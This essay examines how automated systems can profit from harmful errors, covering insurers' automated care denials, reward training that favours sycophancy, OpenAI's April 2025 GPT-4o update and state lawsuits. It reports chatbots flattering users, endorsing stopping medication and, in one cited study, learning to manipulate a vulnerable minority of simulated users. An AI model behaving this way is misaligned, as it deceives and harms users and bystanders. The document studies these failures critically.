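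UnitedHealthcare began refusing more care while it was automating its reviews. Its denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. When the company tested one automated model in 2021, reviews became faster and denials more common. The company's minutes attributed the extra denials to evidence that reviewers had previously missed. That may be true, since a more careful review can find more reasons to refuse. The timing alone doesn't show that the software caused the increase or that the new denials were wrong.

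Appeals are the usual evidence of error, but they are hard to interpret. The lawsuit alleges that only 0.2 percent of patients appealed and that they won about 90 percent of their appeals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises government figures on requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Insurers refused 12 percent, patients or their doctors appealed 18 percent of the refusals, and insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed refusals.

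At those rates, insurers refuse 120 of every 1,000 requests. About 22 of those refusals lead to an appeal, and insurers reverse all but one or two, so roughly 99 refusals stand. A stay costs traditional Medicare about $16,000 on average, so those refusals could save insurers up to $1.6 million, less whatever they spend on alternatives such as care at home. Winning an appeal doesn't undo all the harm, because the initial refusal delayed care by five or six days on average.

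The share of all refusals that are wrong may be lower than 95 percent, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and KFF suggests that insurers may give in to avoid an independent review that could hurt their quality ratings. The figures also can't measure nH Predict's accuracy. They cover requests for admission in June 2024, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the program for such requests in May 2023.

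The Senate report contains clearer evidence of the financial incentive. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. A company could use such predictions to correct its mistakes early, or to refuse care mainly to patients who were unlikely to appeal. The report doesn't establish which use the group intended.

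CVS, another large insurer, found that a model designed to maximise approvals threatened its profits by approving too many requests. It tracked these as "Mistake" approvals and later shelved a plan to require fewer advance approvals because the lost savings would be "too large to move forward". A company that judges its software by savings will correct wrongful approvals, which cost it money, but leave wrongful refusals, which mostly harm the patient.

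### How training on approval rewards flattery

Chatbots are the closest successor to feeds, because the firm again lets software choose what a person reads next and can record how they react. A chatbot can also write its answer to fit what that person wants to hear, while a feed can only choose from existing posts.

After a language model has learned to predict text, the developer collects judgments of its answers and adjusts it to produce answers that score well. The judgments can come from trained raters or from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. A model trained on such preferences learns to agree with people, which researchers call sycophancy.

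Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the developer scores each answer as

score = quality + w × predicted approval

where w is the weight on approval. A candid answer has a quality of 0.8 and a 60 percent chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering one has a quality of 0.7 and an 80 percent chance. At a weight of 0.2 the candid answer wins, with 0.92 to 0.86. At a weight of 1 the flattering answer wins, with 1.50 to 1.40. As with replies on X, the firm can promote the worse answer without anyone intending it, just by setting a weight too high.

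Average ratings may hide harm to a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. A developer that tested such a chatbot on typical users would find little wrong.

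### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the updated model praising absurd business ideas and endorsing decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

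OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no release check specifically for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the good results against a few testers' impressions. It relied on the results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

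Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (The New York Times, 2025) that users of the new version in the A/B test were more likely to come back each day. The staff responsible for the model's behaviour had found that version too eager to validate people and keep them talking. A usage metric outweighed a concern that nobody had quantified, much as it does when product teams choose changes to a feed.

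OpenAI's quick reversal shows it was willing to give up some of this engagement. But the updated model flattered users so much that it was funny, and people shared screenshots. A model that agreed only slightly too often would have embarrassed the company much less.

Some customers also wanted the warmer model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent on a test designed to provoke them. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

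### What flattery does to users' trust

Experiments suggest that people tend to trust flattering answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even in some cases involving deception or illegal behaviour.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In such conflicts, part of the harm falls on the other person, who never spoke to the chatbot and may not know that it gave advice.

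Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on political opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and made people more certain of them. Participants saw these chatbots as unbiased and saw chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased. Users who can't recognise flattery have no reason to switch to a more honest product, so competition gives the firm little reason to offer one.

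Flattery can make people trust a chatbot less. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) reports an experiment in which people found an already warm chatbot less authentic, and trusted it less, when it also changed its views to match theirs. A more neutral chatbot gained trust when it did the same. A firm that wants to keep its users therefore has some reason to avoid obvious flattery, but more reason to make its flattery subtle.

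These experiments mostly measured what people felt or intended after a short conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied actual use. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a delusion. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential for distortion, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. A developer that trained on those ratings without correcting for this could make the problem worse.

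### Who pays for the answers

Until 2026, ChatGPT earned most of its money from subscriptions and business customers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of ads for US adults on its free and cheapest plans, and the test began in February. It said the ads would not influence answers or appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health, and that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Anthropic responded by promising to keep Claude free of ads. Meta had already begun using people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the ads in their feeds.

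If each conversation brings in ad revenue, a chatbot that people return to more often is worth more to the firm, even if the ads sit in a separate box and don't affect the answers. OpenAI's promise about time spent doesn't rule out other usage targets. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025, before the ads arrived, the head of ChatGPT warned staff of intense competition and set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

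Business customers, however, press developers to reduce the mistakes they can see. A company that buys a coding assistant loses money if the assistant praises a broken program, because the program fails and someone has to repair it. Reuters reported in October 2025 that businesses supplied about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. A developer with many such customers has a good reason to reduce false reassurance, and consumers who use the same model may benefit too.

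This protection covers only errors that hurt the buyer. CVS tested its software carefully and noticed the approvals that cost it money. A business that bought a chatbot to handle complaints might be happy with one that persuaded customers to give up. Subscribers are also an imperfect check, since some asked OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, which it had found more sycophantic than its replacement.

### The states' case against OpenAI

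On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI in their own courts. They accuse it of breaking consumer protection laws in what prosecutors called a reckless pursuit of profit, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). The states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports these claims and adds that Florida had sued in June and that OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

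OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards.

Both sides can cite the GPT-4o update. The states can point out that OpenAI rewarded the model for users' approval and released it despite testers' doubts. OpenAI can answer that it withdrew the update within days and published an explanation, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to profit from flattery. Neither argument is enough to establish whether ChatGPT caused a particular injury.

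Proving that a chatbot caused harm may be easier than it was with feeds, because a chatbot leaves a written record of what it told the user, while a feed's effect may depend on hundreds of videos that were each harmless. OpenAI also can't simply blame another person's post, because its own model wrote the answer. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) discusses the suits alongside Meta's settlement with the states, but the attorneys general have so far won nothing from OpenAI.

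### When an error is likely to pay

| Case | Who delegated | Who bore the error | What the firm gained or lost | How long correction took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House buying | Zillow | Zillow | Wrote down $304 million in one quarter | Months |
| Share trading | Knight Capital | Knight and its shareholders | Lost over $460 million | 45 minutes |
| Rent setting | Landlords using RealPage | Tenants, according to the lawsuits | Higher rents, then nearly $360 million in settlements with renters | Seven years from the start of the period covered to the federal settlement |
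| Nursing care | UnitedHealth, though it denies that the software decides | Patients, according to the lawsuit | Savings on refused care | Unresolved after three years |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | Users and people close to them | More daily returns in a test, then bad publicity | About four days |

Comparing these cases with engagement-ranked feeds suggests that a harmful error is more likely to profit the firm when the person who pays the firm is not the person the error affects, when the harm is spread over many people or appears late, and when the cause is hard to prove. It is also more likely to do so when rivals can copy the practice, so a firm that gives it up may lose business to those that don't.

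Feeds meet all four conditions. Advertisers pay while users and bystanders bear the harm, and much of that harm is slow and hard to trace. Reels and Shorts show how quickly rivals can copy a successful design. Knight meets none of the conditions, and it stopped its error within the hour. Zillow had rivals who also bought houses by algorithm, but copying the practice only gave them the same risk. Zillow's losses appeared only when it tried to sell the houses, which helps explain why it took months to react.

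Insurance meets most of the conditions. The government provides much of the money, and a member may choose a plan years before needing a nursing facility. A patient who gets worse at home can't easily prove that a longer stay would have helped. It is less clear that insurers copy one another. PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in nursing and long-term care, reports that refusal rates for nursing facility admissions ranged from 0.4 to 23 percent across 19 insurers. Some of that variation may reflect different patients or different rules on which stays need approval, but the range should be much narrower if competition forced every insurer to refuse as often as possible.

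GPT-4o also met most of the conditions, since most of its users paid nothing and it could harm people who had never used it. Yet OpenAI corrected the error within days. The conditions better explain milder sycophancy, which is harder to notice and which Cheng and colleagues found in models from every company they tested.

Rent setting fits the pattern worst. Tenants pay the landlord directly and notice a rent increase immediately, so by the first condition, the landlords who made the error should have suffered for it. They didn't, apparently because tenants who looked elsewhere found buildings that used the same software. The list therefore needs a fifth condition, that the people affected have no better alternative. This condition also applies to the students who would pay to have everyone quit TikTok but wouldn't quit alone.

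It is easy to fit five conditions to six cases, especially when the conditions were drawn from those cases. A fairer test would be to apply the conditions to new products before anyone knows the outcome. If the conditions are right, harmful flattery should last longest in free companion chatbots that sell advertising, whose users grow attached to them and can't easily tell comfort from good advice. It should disappear much sooner from coding assistants that businesses pay for.
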